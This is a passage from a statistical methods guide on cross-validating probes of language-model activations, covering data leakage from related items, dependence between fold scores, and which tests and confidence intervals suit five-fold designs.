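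Recording each item's group when creating the data is safer than reconstructing it later by comparing strings, which can miss shared material. In Bayizere's corpus of medical messages, some phrases contain others. If the longer phrase is in the training set and the shorter one is in the test set, a check for exact matches finds no overlap, although the training set contains the full text of the shorter phrase. Bayizere therefore treats nested phrases as one group. The program that matched messages to phrases also failed at first for phrases ending in a full stop, because the message generator had removed the stop. At the time, 57 of the 100 phrases ended in sentence punctuation.

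Searching for identical vectors matters because duplicates can give a probe an almost perfect score even when there is little to separate. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) included a control with two models fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data, where a probe should have found little to separate. But the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was close to 1 because identical vectors were in both training and test folds. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold removed the leak.

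### Choosing the group

The choice of group depends on how the tokens are related and on what the claim is about.

| Group | What it keeps together | What the accuracy then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Tokens that share a context | New sentences, possibly from the same documents |
| Document | Sentences with the same topic and writer | New documents |
| Template or scenario | Texts built on one pattern | New patterns |
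| Minimal pair | Two versions of a text that differ in one respect | New pairs |
| Lemma | All forms of one dictionary word | New words |

*Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to find biased sentences in news stories. Its F1 score was 49.89 when sentences from one story could fall on both sides of the split, and 42.16 when each story stayed on one side. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so the drop could be smaller for a probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models assign responsibility and blame, grouped its data by scenario. Each of its eight folds held out one type of setting, such as a company or a laboratory, for testing.

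Leakage can occur within a single long sequence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by random processes with hidden states. They used probes to predict the probabilities of those states from the activations at each position. Neighboring positions have similar probabilities, so a random split puts test positions next to training positions with almost the same answer. They compared the random split with two stricter ones, in which they either trained the probe on a continuous block of positions or tested it on a different sequence.

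Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² (the share of variance that the probe explains) was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the block and 0.976 with a new sequence. But for one process and the model Qwen3.5-9B, the three values were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74. In that family of processes, R² fell steadily as one parameter increased, but the random split hid this trend.

### Related tokens with the same label

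A language model's unembedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the model uses these rows to score possible next tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a token's row whether the token belongs to a category, such as nouns for animals. It used 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet, training on two thirds of the rows and testing on the rest.

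The vocabulary contains several variants of many words, such as "dog" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. Of the 3,249 test tokens in the category, 1,199 (37%) had a variant of the same lemma in the training set. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with all variants of a lemma on the same side of the split. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the median balanced accuracy at the end of training fell from 0.874 to 0.841. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on members and non-members of the category, so guessing gives 0.5. Leakage therefore accounted for about 9% of the median's apparent advantage over chance. In the larger Pythia-1B, the median fell by 0.060.

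One category, nouns for relations, did much worse than the medians suggest. It had only 24 tokens from 14 lemmas, and with grouped lemmas its balanced accuracy was 0.500 at every stage of training, so all of its apparent success came from variants of training words. The study's main finding, that categories become decodable within a short period early in training, still held under the stricter split. He and colleagues compared the splits in detail at two early stages, where the median difference was at most 0.005.

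Activation vectors, unlike unembedding rows, vary with context, which makes it harder for a probe to memorize words. Grouping them by lemma is also harder, since common words occur in nearly every set of sentences. Testing only on words absent from training would mean testing mostly on rare words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) offers a way to measure memorization instead. The researchers split the training sentences randomly in half, trained the probe on one half, and compared its test accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. The two sets of words are similarly rare.

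One study probed a Czech–English translation model for parts of speech. With context-free word vectors, a linear probe was more accurate on seen words than on unseen words, by 24.1 points with 50 training sentences and 5.4 points with 30,000. With contextual vectors, the gap was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and vanished with 30,000, although a small neural network probe still showed a gap of 1.6 points. Splitting by sentence may therefore be enough for a linear probe with plenty of data, but this method cannot measure the effect for very frequent words, which appear in both halves.

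If an item combines two words, the probe may memorize either of them. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe had to recognize general terms for specific ones, such as "bird" for "robin". The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when it had seen the specific word in training, and below 0.60 when it had seen neither word.

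He et al. met the same problem in a task of deciding which of two numbers is greater. They kept each pair of numbers in one fold, but a number such as 64 also occurred in other pairs. Probes reached accuracies of 0.86 to 0.89 even on an untrained model, probably by learning a value for each number. He et al. therefore do not take high accuracy on this task as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

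### How leakage can lower accuracy

Leakage lowers accuracy when related items have opposite labels. The NQ-Swap dataset has questions with two versions of a passage, one of which gives a wrong answer that conflicts with what a language model is likely to have learned. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on 852 activations from such pairs to detect the conflict. When Yen split the rows at random, one version of a passage could be in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept the two versions together, accuracy was 0.56.

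To see how this happens, subtract the average activation from all vectors, and write the two vectors of a pair as c + d and c − d. Here c is what the versions have in common and d is half of their difference. Suppose that c + d is in the training set with the label "conflict". Training adds some multiple of c + d to the probe's weights. This changes the probe's score for c − d by the same multiple of

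(c + d) · (c − d) = |c|² − |d|²,

which is positive whenever the versions have more in common than separates them. The probe then tends to call the other version a conflict too, which is wrong. If both versions are in the training set, one pushes the score for c up and the other pushes it down, so the probe has to rely on d.

In a random five-fold split, about 80% of test items have their counterpart in the training set. A probe that copied the counterpart's label, and guessed when there was none, would be right only 10% of the time. An accuracy that far below chance is easy to recognize as an error, but a weaker leak of this kind is harder to notice because it may only make a good probe look mediocre. Yen also advises against using leaky accuracies to choose a layer.

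### When grouping changes little

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and let the model continue. Their probes predicted from hidden states whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it. One question could produce up to 15 continuations, so an ungrouped split could put some in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping all continuations of a question in one fold changed the accuracy by less than two points on every prediction task. The change may have been small because Jia and Mu had compressed 10,752 activation values to 128 before training, which gives a probe less opportunity to memorize questions.

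Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found an even smaller effect, although their data also contained related items with opposite labels, as NQ-Swap does. Their probes detected whether an earlier step of an arithmetic problem contained an error, and each problem appeared in a clean and a corrupted version. Holding out whole problems changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. The AUROC was above 0.99 with either split, so the difference between clean and corrupted versions was evidently easy to detect and much the same in all problems. In Yen's data at layer 8, the conflict was barely detectable even with the correct split, so the resemblance between versions affected the results more than the conflict did.

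These cases suggest that grouping matters most when related items have similar activations, when their labels mostly agree or mostly disagree, and when the probe has no strong signal that holds across groups. Researchers usually have to run the grouped split to learn how strong that signal is, so the grouped split should be the default, with the ungrouped result as a comparison at most. The difference between the two can also be small on average but larger for some labels or layers, as the category of relations shows.

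Leakage can also distort comparisons between probes, because a more flexible classifier may benefit more from it. *Refnd* (2026) compared a small neural network with a linear model on datasets of biological sequences. Under a random split, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the true values, against 0.599 for the linear model. When the split kept similar sequences on the same side, the correlations were 0.575 and 0.553, which reduced the network's advantage by about two thirds.

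Grouping cannot remove a misleading cue that occurs in every group. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that used only word counts predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the folds were grouped by prompt text. Finding such cues requires a baseline like this one rather than a different split.

### The costs of grouping

Grouping tokens leaves fewer units to divide among the folds. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) had only 28 idiomatic phrases. It trained on 21 of them and tested on the other 7, then repeated this with other random sets of 7. The repetitions show how much the result depends on which phrases are tested, but the sample is still only 28 phrases.

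Groups can also be very unequal in size. One sentence generated half of Bayizere's rows, so the fold containing it would have at least half of the data. With uneven folds, the average of the fold accuracies can differ from the accuracy over all tokens, and a fold may lack one of the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* avoids both problems by pooling the held-out predictions from all folds before computing an overall balanced accuracy.

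When items link two groups, some items must be discarded to keep the training and test groups separate. Cao and colleagues divided lemmas into four folds and, for each fold, discarded every pair that joined a training lemma to a test lemma. If lemmas fall into equal folds at random, this removes about 37.5% of the pairs for each fold, and a full round of cross-validation tests only about a quarter of all pairs. The folds also differed in their mix of semantic relations because the split was not stratified, so Cao and colleagues repeated the cross-validation ten times.

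Splitting by a coarser group also changes the estimand to accuracy on a harder task. If the 200 sentences of the invented study came from ten articles, a split by article would estimate accuracy on new articles, and each probe would train on only eight articles. Accuracy might fall because the split stopped the leak, because new articles are harder, or because eight articles offer too little variety. Comparing the two splits cannot separate these causes. Balcells and colleagues suggest that their largest drop was partly because a continuous block covers too few of the possible states, but they did not test this.

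The claim should therefore determine how tokens are grouped. Splitting by sentence is appropriate for a claim about other sentences from the same ten articles, but a claim about newspaper text in general requires splitting by article. A claim that activations encode part of speech beyond the identity of each word requires a test on words that were not in the training folds, even if accuracy is lower there.

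## Why does the spread between folds misstate the uncertainty?

Even if a researcher draws all 200 sentences independently and splits them by sentence, the scores of the five folds depend on one another because they share training data. In the invented study, the spread between folds gave a standard error of 0.53 points for the probe's advantage, but the formula assumes five independent scores. The dependence between folds often makes the true standard error larger.

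### How fold scores depend on one another

If the 120 training sentences that two probes share are unusually informative, both probes will do better than average. Each fold is also part of the training data for the probes tested on the other four, so a fold full of odd sentences can lower its own score and change the others.

With only two folds, the training sets would not overlap, but each half would still train the probe tested on the other half.

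Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, reduce all this dependence to three numbers. Let n now be the number of sentences and m the number in each fold, and give each sentence one score, such as the probe's advantage on it. If the sentences are independent draws and their order does not affect training, the covariance matrix of the n scores has only three distinct entries:

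- σ², the variance of one sentence's score
- ω, the covariance between two sentences in the same fold, which share a probe
- γ, the covariance between two sentences in different folds

The variance of the cross-validated mean is the sum of all n² entries divided by n². The matrix contains σ² n times, ω n(m − 1) times and γ n(n − m) times, so

Var(mean) = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

In the invented study, with 200 sentences in folds of 40, the variance is 0.005σ² + 0.195ω + 0.8γ. The first term is what the variance would be if the scores were independent. Because the coefficient of γ is 160 times that of σ², very small covariances matter. If ω and γ were each 0.5% of σ², the variance would nearly double, and the standard error of the advantage would rise from 0.85 to 1.20 points.

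### What the spread leaves out

When γ is positive, the fold scores tend to rise and fall together from one study to the next. Within a single study, a common shift moves all five scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their spread.

A lemma by Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose K fold scores have the same mean, the same variance v, and a correlation of r between any two. Then the squared standard deviation across folds has an expected value of

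v(1 − r),

while the true variance of their mean is

v[r + (1 − r)/K].

The usual formula divides the squared standard deviation by K, which gives v(1 − r)/K on average. This falls short of the true variance by rv, which equals γ. The ratio of the true variance to the usual estimate is

1 + Kr/(1 − r).

With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, the ratio is 1 + 1/0.8, or 2.25, so the standard error should be 1.5 times as large. The table shows the standard error of 0.53 points after the same correction for other correlations.

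| Correlation between folds | True variance ÷ usual estimate | Corrected standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.30 |

The value 0.2 is the share of the data in each test fold. Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t-test uses this share in place of the unknown correlation. The real correlation may be higher or lower, and it can be negative.

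The spread of only five scores is also noisy. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation would fall between 0.35 and 1.67 times its true value in 95% of studies. For a correct standard error of 0.85 points, that range would run from 0.30 to 1.42 points. Chance alone could therefore explain why the folds gave 0.53 points in the invented study and the sentences gave 0.85. The estimate from 200 sentences is much less noisy, but it essentially measures σ²/n and leaves out the terms with ω and γ.

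### Why one run is not enough to estimate the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no variance estimator computed from the scores of one cross-validation run is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Estimating ω and γ from the 200 scores and putting them into the variance formula therefore cannot guarantee an unbiased estimate.

The proof starts from the fact that the variance is a combination of σ², ω and γ, which are all averages of squares or of products of two scores. An estimator that is right for every distribution can therefore contain only such squares and products. By symmetry, it is enough to consider three statistics: the average squared score, the average product of two scores from the same fold, and the average product of two scores from different folds. If μ is the expected score, their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ². Giving them weights a, b and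 c produces an estimator with the expected value

aσ² + bω + cγ + (a + b + c)μ².

To match the variance formula whatever the values of σ², ω and γ, the weights must be

a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n, c = (n − m)/n,

and these add up to 1. But μ² does not appear in the variance, so the weights must also add up to 0. No weights satisfy both conditions.

With independent data, researchers avoid this problem by subtracting the sample mean from every score, which removes μ². In cross-validation, the subtraction also removes the part that all the scores share, which the researcher needs to measure.

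The 200 scores from one run can be split into 195 independent comparisons of sentences within folds, four independent comparisons between folds, and one overall mean. The comparisons within folds give information about σ² − ω, and those between folds about σ² + (m − 1)ω − mγ. The variance of the overall mean depends on a different combination, σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ. One run gives only one overall mean, so there is no spread from which to estimate this combination.

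Dividing the same sentences into new folds does not provide an independent observation. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) splits the variance of a cross-validation estimate into sampling variance, which comes from the choice of sentences, and split noise, which comes from assigning them to folds. The spread between repeated cross-validations on the same data estimates only the split noise. Under a condition that limits the joint effects of several observations, split noise is a negligible part of the total variance in large samples. A researcher who repeats five-fold cross-validation 100 times and divides the standard deviation of the results by 10 can therefore report a tiny standard error without collecting any new sentences.

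Under the theorem, an estimator may still have little bias for a particular kind of probe and data, and extra assumptions can make an unbiased one possible. If the researcher knew that γ was zero, for example, the weight c would no longer have to equal (n − m)/n, and the contradiction would disappear. The theorem also does not cover methods that train additional probes, such as nested cross-validation. But Bengio and Grandvalet could not rule out a large bias in general. With five folds, their limits on γ range from −σ²/4 to σ².

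### How large the error can be

Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 inputs. In data without outliers, γ contributed a large part of the variance when samples were small, but little when they were large, because all ten training sets then produced nearly the same model. They then replaced an average of 5% of the examples with outliers whose inputs and noise had 100 times the usual variance. In these data, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 training examples per input.

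Squared error magnifies the effect of outliers, whereas accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally. The simulation is still relevant to probes because outliers also change the trained model. If a few unusual sentences noticeably change a probe's weights, the scores of several folds can change together.

Bates and colleagues simulated a case closer to probing. They generated 90 observations with 1,000 independent features, only four of which affected the label, and set the signal so that the best possible classifier had a 20% error rate. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and used ten-fold cross-validation. In 1,000 repetitions, nominal 90% intervals for the error missed the true value 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

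These intervals used the 90 individual errors rather than the ten fold scores. Using the sentence as the unit of analysis therefore does not solve the problem, although it avoids the noise of a standard deviation computed from a few folds.

Probes often have even more dimensions relative to the number of training sentences. The invented study, for example, has thousands of activation values per sentence and only 160 training sentences. But activations are not independent random features, and the information about a label may be spread over many of them. In the simulation, the intervals still missed about 30% of the time when neighboring features had a correlation of 0.5. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights might do better than the sparse classifier that Bates and colleagues used. Their result is a reason for caution about this kind of design, but it does not estimate the error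 rate for probes.

More data and fewer dimensions reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 200 observations and 1,000 features, the intervals missed the average error over training sets about 22% of the time. With 100 observations and only 20 features, the intervals for unpenalized logistic regression missed it 12% or 17% of the time, depending on signal strength.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested intervals based on fold scores on 2,047 real tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Nominal 95% intervals, built from 1.96 times the standard error across folds, had only 55% coverage. Correlation between folds is probably not the only cause. With five independent, normally distributed scores, using 1.96 instead of 2.78 would by itself reduce coverage to 88%. Roth also notes that the true performance on real data is unobservable, so some of the misses may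 come from errors in the reference values. Using the full standard deviation across folds, without dividing it by √5, raised coverage to about 87%.

### When simpler intervals work

Theory justifies the ordinary standard error in large samples. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that, for a sufficiently stable learning method, the cross-validated error is approximately normal around the average true error of the K trained models. The sample variance of the individual scores is then enough to build a confidence interval. For right-or-wrong scores on independent examples, this is the usual interval for a proportion. For the advantage in the invented study, the method gives the standard error over sentences, 0.85 points.

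This result is compatible with Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem because it concerns large samples and stable methods rather than every possible distribution. It also has a different estimand, the average true accuracy of the five trained probes. If the training sentences happen to produce five unusually good probes, this average is higher too, so the shared gain is part of the quantity that the interval should contain. The same gain would be an error if the estimand were the average accuracy over all training sets.

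Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on particle-physics and flight-delay data, drawing 500 samples at each size from 700 to 11,000 observations. They used ten folds and stable versions of penalized linear models, neural networks and random forests. Coverage was close to 95% even with 700 observations. When they weakened the penalty on a neural network and let the trees of a random forest grow deeper, every test for comparing two methods except the one based on a single split rejected true null hypotheses too often.

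The same unstable methods still gave good intervals for the error of a single method. In a comparison, shared mistakes cancel, so the ordinary noise σ² is smaller and instability accounts for more of the remaining variation. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) gives an extreme example with the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. Cross-validation intervals had accurate coverage for one Lasso model but far too little for the difference between two with slightly different penalties, and this can happen at any sample size. Probing studies that compare neighboring layers or slightly different probes could have the same problem. A comparison with a fixed baseline is less exposed to it, because only the probe changes with the training data.

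A few hundred sentences may also be too few for the theory to guarantee much. Bayle and colleagues give an upper bound on the variance that their approximation neglects:

1.5 · n · (1 − 1/K) · (instability),

where the instability is at most the mean squared change in the score of a new example when one training example is replaced. Suppose each sentence has a single label, and replacing one training sentence changes whether the probe is right on one new sentence in 1,000. With 200 sentences and five folds, the bound is 1.5 × 200 × 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.24. At 72% accuracy, the main part of the variance is only about 0.2 on the same scale. The neglected part may in fact be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show that it is. Bates and colleagues likewise doubt whether stability holds in small samples or with many dimensions.

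Claims about a probing procedure need a theorem for the average over training sets. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (Austern and Zhou, 2020) proves one under stronger stability conditions. The variance then also includes a term for differences in true performance between trained models and a term for the covariance between an observation's effect as a test case and its effect as a training case. Because the covariance can be negative, the ordinary standard error can be too small or too large.

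Both additional parts vanish in large samples if the researcher reports the same smooth loss that training minimizes, because a small change in the weights has almost no effect on the expected loss at its minimum. This applies to an unpenalized logistic probe if the researcher reports log loss, which its training minimizes. But the weights that minimize log loss need not maximize accuracy, so a small change in them can raise or lower accuracy. Both parts therefore remain when the researcher reports accuracy.

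Austern and Zhou illustrate this with a simple classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearer mean. If the two folds behaved independently, two-fold cross-validation would halve the variance of a single split. In simulations, it divided the variance of the accuracy by about 1.6 for one population and about 2.4 for another. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a smoothing method, evaluated by the squared error of its predicted probabilities. The parts that the ordinary formula omits made up 45% of the leading term of the variance, which would make the standard error about 26% too small.

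Austern and Zhou also propose an estimator of the full variance. The researcher runs cross-validation on half of the data, replaces one observation with one from the other half, runs it again, and repeats this for every observation in the first half. The sum of the squared changes, multiplied by half the sample size, estimates n times the variance. In a ridge regression example, nominal 95% intervals had 93% coverage with 20 observations and about 95% with 40 or more. The method requires too much computation for large models and datasets, but with 200 sentences and five folds it would need only about 500 probe fits. However, each probe would train on 80 sentences, which makes the stability conditions harder to defend.

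## Which tests and intervals can be used with five folds?

The two-sided p-value for the probe's 2.6-point advantage in the invented study ranges from 0.00002 to 0.0625, depending on the test. All the tests use the same 4,000 classifications, but they differ in what they treat as an independent observation and in how they account for shared training data.

| Test | Counts as independent | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Two-sided p |
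|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test on tokens | 4,000 tokens | 0.61 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.00002 |
| Paired t-test on sentences | 200 sentences | 0.85 | 0.9 to 4.3 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary t-test on folds | 5 folds | 0.53 | 1.1 to 4.1 | 0.008 |
| Corrected resampled t-test | None (assumes folds correlate at 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.4 to 4.8 | 0.031 |
| Sign-flip or Wilcoxon test on folds | 5 folds | none | unbounded | 0.0625 |

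McNemar's test compares the number of tokens that only the probe classified correctly with the number that only the baseline did. If exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the tokens, as assumed earlier, these numbers are 352 and 248. The test assumes that the 4,000 tokens are independent, but tokens in the same sentence are correlated, so its p-value is much too small.

### The ordinary t-test on folds

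The ordinary t-test divides the mean advantage by the standard error across folds, which gives 2.6/0.53, or 4.87. Under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.008. This calculation assumes the five fold scores are normally distributed and ignores the dependence between them.

Nadeau and Bengio proved that, for normally distributed scores, the t statistic is too large by a factor of the square root of the variance ratio given earlier, 1 + Kr/(1 − r). With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, the statistic is 1.5 times too large, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about 14% of studies in which there is no effect.

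Collecting more sentences makes each fold score more precise, but there are still only five scores. Austern and Zhou point out that the variance across folds consistently estimates how much trained models differ in true performance only if the number of folds grows without limit.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces the factor 1/J in the variance of the mean with

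1/J + n₂/n₁,

where J is the number of test scores, n₁ the size of each training set and n₂ the size of each test set. In the invented study the factor is 1/5 + 40/160, or 0.45. The standard error rises from 0.53 to 0.80 points, the t statistic falls to 3.25, and the p-value becomes 0.031.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the second term for random splits, in which the researcher draws each test set without regard to the earlier ones. For simplicity, they assumed that the score on an example depends on the example and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two test scores are then correlated only because their test sets overlap. Two random test sets of n₂ examples, drawn from a total of n, share n₂²/n examples on average. If the score on one example has variance v, each test score has variance v/n₂ and two test scores have covariance v/n, so their correlation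 is n₂/n. Substituting this correlation into the formula for the variance of correlated scores gives the term n₂/n₁.

In K-fold cross-validation, the test sets never overlap, so under the same assumption the fold scores would be uncorrelated and need no correction. Any correlation between them comes from the training data, which the assumption leaves out. The derivation therefore does not support the value of 0.2 for five folds, which is a convention borrowed from random splits. The table shows how often three results occur when there is no effect and the fold scores are normally distributed.

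| True correlation between folds | Ordinary t-test significant at 5% | Corrected t-test significant at 5% | All five folds in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 16% | 33% |

The corrected test is cautious if the true correlation is below 0.2 and too lenient if it is above. Nadeau and Bengio expected their assumption to work for learning methods that change little from one training set to another, such as simple parametric models and support vector machines. They expected problems with decision trees and with nearest-neighbor methods, which classify an example by the most similar training examples. A strongly penalized linear probe is one of the methods that change little.

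Nevertheless, the correction worked well in a simulation with both kinds of unstable method. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 images from a dataset of printed letters and tested hypotheses about a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and the difference between them. The uncorrected t-test on 15 random splits rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. The corrected test rejected them at most slightly more than 10% of the time. These results are for random splits, so they support the five-fold version only indirectly.

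### Sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests on folds

A sign-flip test does not assume normality. It reverses the signs of the fold advantages in every possible combination and counts how many combinations give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five folds have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The probe beat the baseline in all five folds, so only the observed combination and its reverse are that extreme, and the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

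With five folds, the test's two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.0625, even if the advantage is 20 points in every fold, so the result can never be significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test can reach 0.031, but it is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results.

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.031 with six folds and 0.002 with ten. A researcher can therefore make a significant result possible by splitting the same 200 sentences into more folds, although this adds no evidence.

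The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the advantages with their ranks. It has the same 32 sign combinations, so its smallest two-sided p-value is also 0.0625. A normal approximation to the test, without a continuity correction, gives 0.043 when all five advantages have the same sign. A two-sided Wilcoxon p-value of 0.043 reported from five folds probably comes from this approximation, which is unsuitable for so few observations.

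With five accuracies each for the probe and the baseline, the Mann–Whitney test can give a two-sided p-value as low as 2/252, or about 0.008. However, it treats the two sets of accuracies as unrelated, ignoring the pairing by fold.

All these tests also assume that the folds are independent. If the folds' advantages are positively correlated and one is positive by chance, the others are more likely to be positive too. With a correlation of 0.2, all five advantages have the same sign in about 15% of studies with no effect, so even the largest p-value in the table, 0.0625, is too small.

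Inverting the sign-flip test gives a confidence interval containing every advantage that the test would not reject. At the 95% level, the test rejects no value, so the interval is unbounded. At the 93.75% level, the interval runs from the lowest fold advantage to the highest, here from 1.0 to 4.0 points. The 93.75% level is correct only if the fold advantages are independent and symmetrically distributed around their true mean.

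### Tests on sentences

A researcher who has saved the held-out predictions can pool them across folds and test whether the mean of the 200 sentence advantages differs from zero. The mean divided by its standard error is 2.6/0.85, or 3.06, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Bayle and colleagues supplied the theory for the corresponding interval.

You can calculate its standard deviation using each sentence's deviation from either the overall mean or the mean of that sentence's fold. In the invented study, these methods give 12.00 and 12.07 points, so the choice makes no practical difference.

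The sentence test and the corrected fold test have similar standard errors, 0.85 and 0.80 points, but their p-values differ by a factor of about 15 because the corrected fold test has only four degrees of freedom. With so few, the t distribution makes large values much more likely, to allow for the noise in a standard deviation estimated from five scores.

A sign-flip test can also use sentences as its units. It flips the signs of all the token differences in a sentence together, which preserves the correlation within the sentence. With 200 sentences, the smallest attainable p-value is no longer a practical limit. If the sentences come from only ten articles, the test should flip the signs for each whole article together, and the smallest attainable p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

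All these versions treat the five trained probes as fixed. For a claim about the probing procedure, 0.002 is too small if retraining changes the advantage appreciably in ways the folds share.

The sentence test also requires a measure that is an average of sentence scores. The AUROC is not such an average, because it compares positive examples with negative ones across the whole test set. Bayle and colleagues cite LeDell and co-authors, who derived a central limit theorem and a variance estimate specifically for the cross-validated AUROC.

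### Repeated cross-validation

Some researchers repeat five-fold cross-validation with new random folds to get more than five scores, but this adds no new sentences to the dataset. Nadeau and Bengio showed that the variance of the mean score never falls below the covariance between two scores, however many random splits the researcher adds.

Suppose the researcher repeats the invented study 100 times, which gives 500 fold scores, and retraining barely changes how well the probe does on each sentence. The standard deviation of the fold scores would then settle near

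12 × √(1/40 − 1/200) = 1.7 points.

The ordinary t-test would divide this standard deviation by √500 and give a standard error of 0.08 points, as if the researcher had collected more than 20,000 sentences. The corrected test would multiply the variance by 1/500 + 40/160, or 0.252, and give a standard error of 0.85 points.

This is the standard error from the 200 sentences. With many repetitions, the corrected test therefore nearly matches the sentence test, and neither accounts for chance effects of training that all the splits share. Repetition still helps because it removes the dependence on a single random division into folds.

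The repetitions also have to produce different folds. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, a study of Parkinson's disease data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) shuffled the rows of the same recordings ten times and got ten identical divisions from GroupKFold, a common program for grouped splits. This happened because GroupKFold assigns groups to folds by size. They got ten different divisions after switching to a program that shuffles the groups themselves.

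### Bootstraps that retrain the probe

The cluster bootstrap described earlier keeps the trained probes fixed. To include the effect of training, each bootstrap repetition must draw 200 sentences with replacement, divide them into folds, train five new probes and recompute the advantage. This takes several hundred repetitions.

The bootstrap often draws the same sentence more than once. If the program assigns the 200 drawn items to folds at random, about 55% of test items have an identical copy in the training set. The probe may have memorized the labels of these copies, so the bootstrap accuracies come out too high. The program should assign the original sentences to folds and keep all copies of a sentence in the same fold.

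This removes the leak, but the probes will usually be less accurate than in the real study because they train on fewer different sentences. A bootstrap sample of 200 sentences contains only about 127 different ones, so each probe trains on about 101 instead of 160. The spread of the bootstrap results may still be informative, but their center is not a good estimate of accuracy in the real study.

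In 2008, Jiang and co-authors proposed a method that deals with both problems. It holds out all copies of one case at a time, and an optional correction shifts the interval by the difference between the average bootstrap error and the ordinary cross-validated error. In a benchmark of interval methods by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, it needed more than 30,000 model fits with 500 observations, and with 100 observations it did not perform well enough to justify the computation.

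Roth also reran five-fold cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples of each dataset. Nominal 95% intervals had 67% coverage for logistic regression and 22% for decision trees. Roth attributes the result for trees to their instability. However, bootstrap samples contain repeated rows, and copies of the same row in both training and test folds would produce the same pattern, because trees memorize individual examples more easily. In a separate experiment, Roth included copies of 10% of the test rows in the training data, and the standardized inflation was 1.11 for trees and 0.44 for logistic regression.

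### Methods that train additional probes

Three methods estimate the variance by training more probes on parts of the data, and one of them is much weaker than the others.

Dietterich's 5×2 test, from 1998, repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. Each repetition divides the 200 sentences into halves and tests on each half a probe that it trained on the other. If dᵣ is the difference between the advantages on the two halves in repetition r, the estimated squared standard error is

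(1/10) · Σ dᵣ².

The test divides the advantage on only one half of the first repetition by this standard error and compares the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The two training sets in a repetition do not overlap, which removes one source of dependence.

The test has two serious drawbacks. It trains the probes on 100 sentences instead of 160, and it estimates the advantage from only 100 test sentences. If the invented study had the same average advantage and the same standard deviation per sentence under these conditions, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and a typical t statistic would be 2.2, below the threshold of 2.57. In the simulation with printed letters, Nadeau and Bengio found the test less powerful than their own methods, even after handicapping those methods by discarding 40% of the data.

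Intervals built from the 5×2 method can also lose coverage as datasets grow. In the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, coverage for random forests fell sharply from about 90% on small datasets. The method estimates the error of a model trained on half of the data, so when the full dataset gives a clearly better model, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

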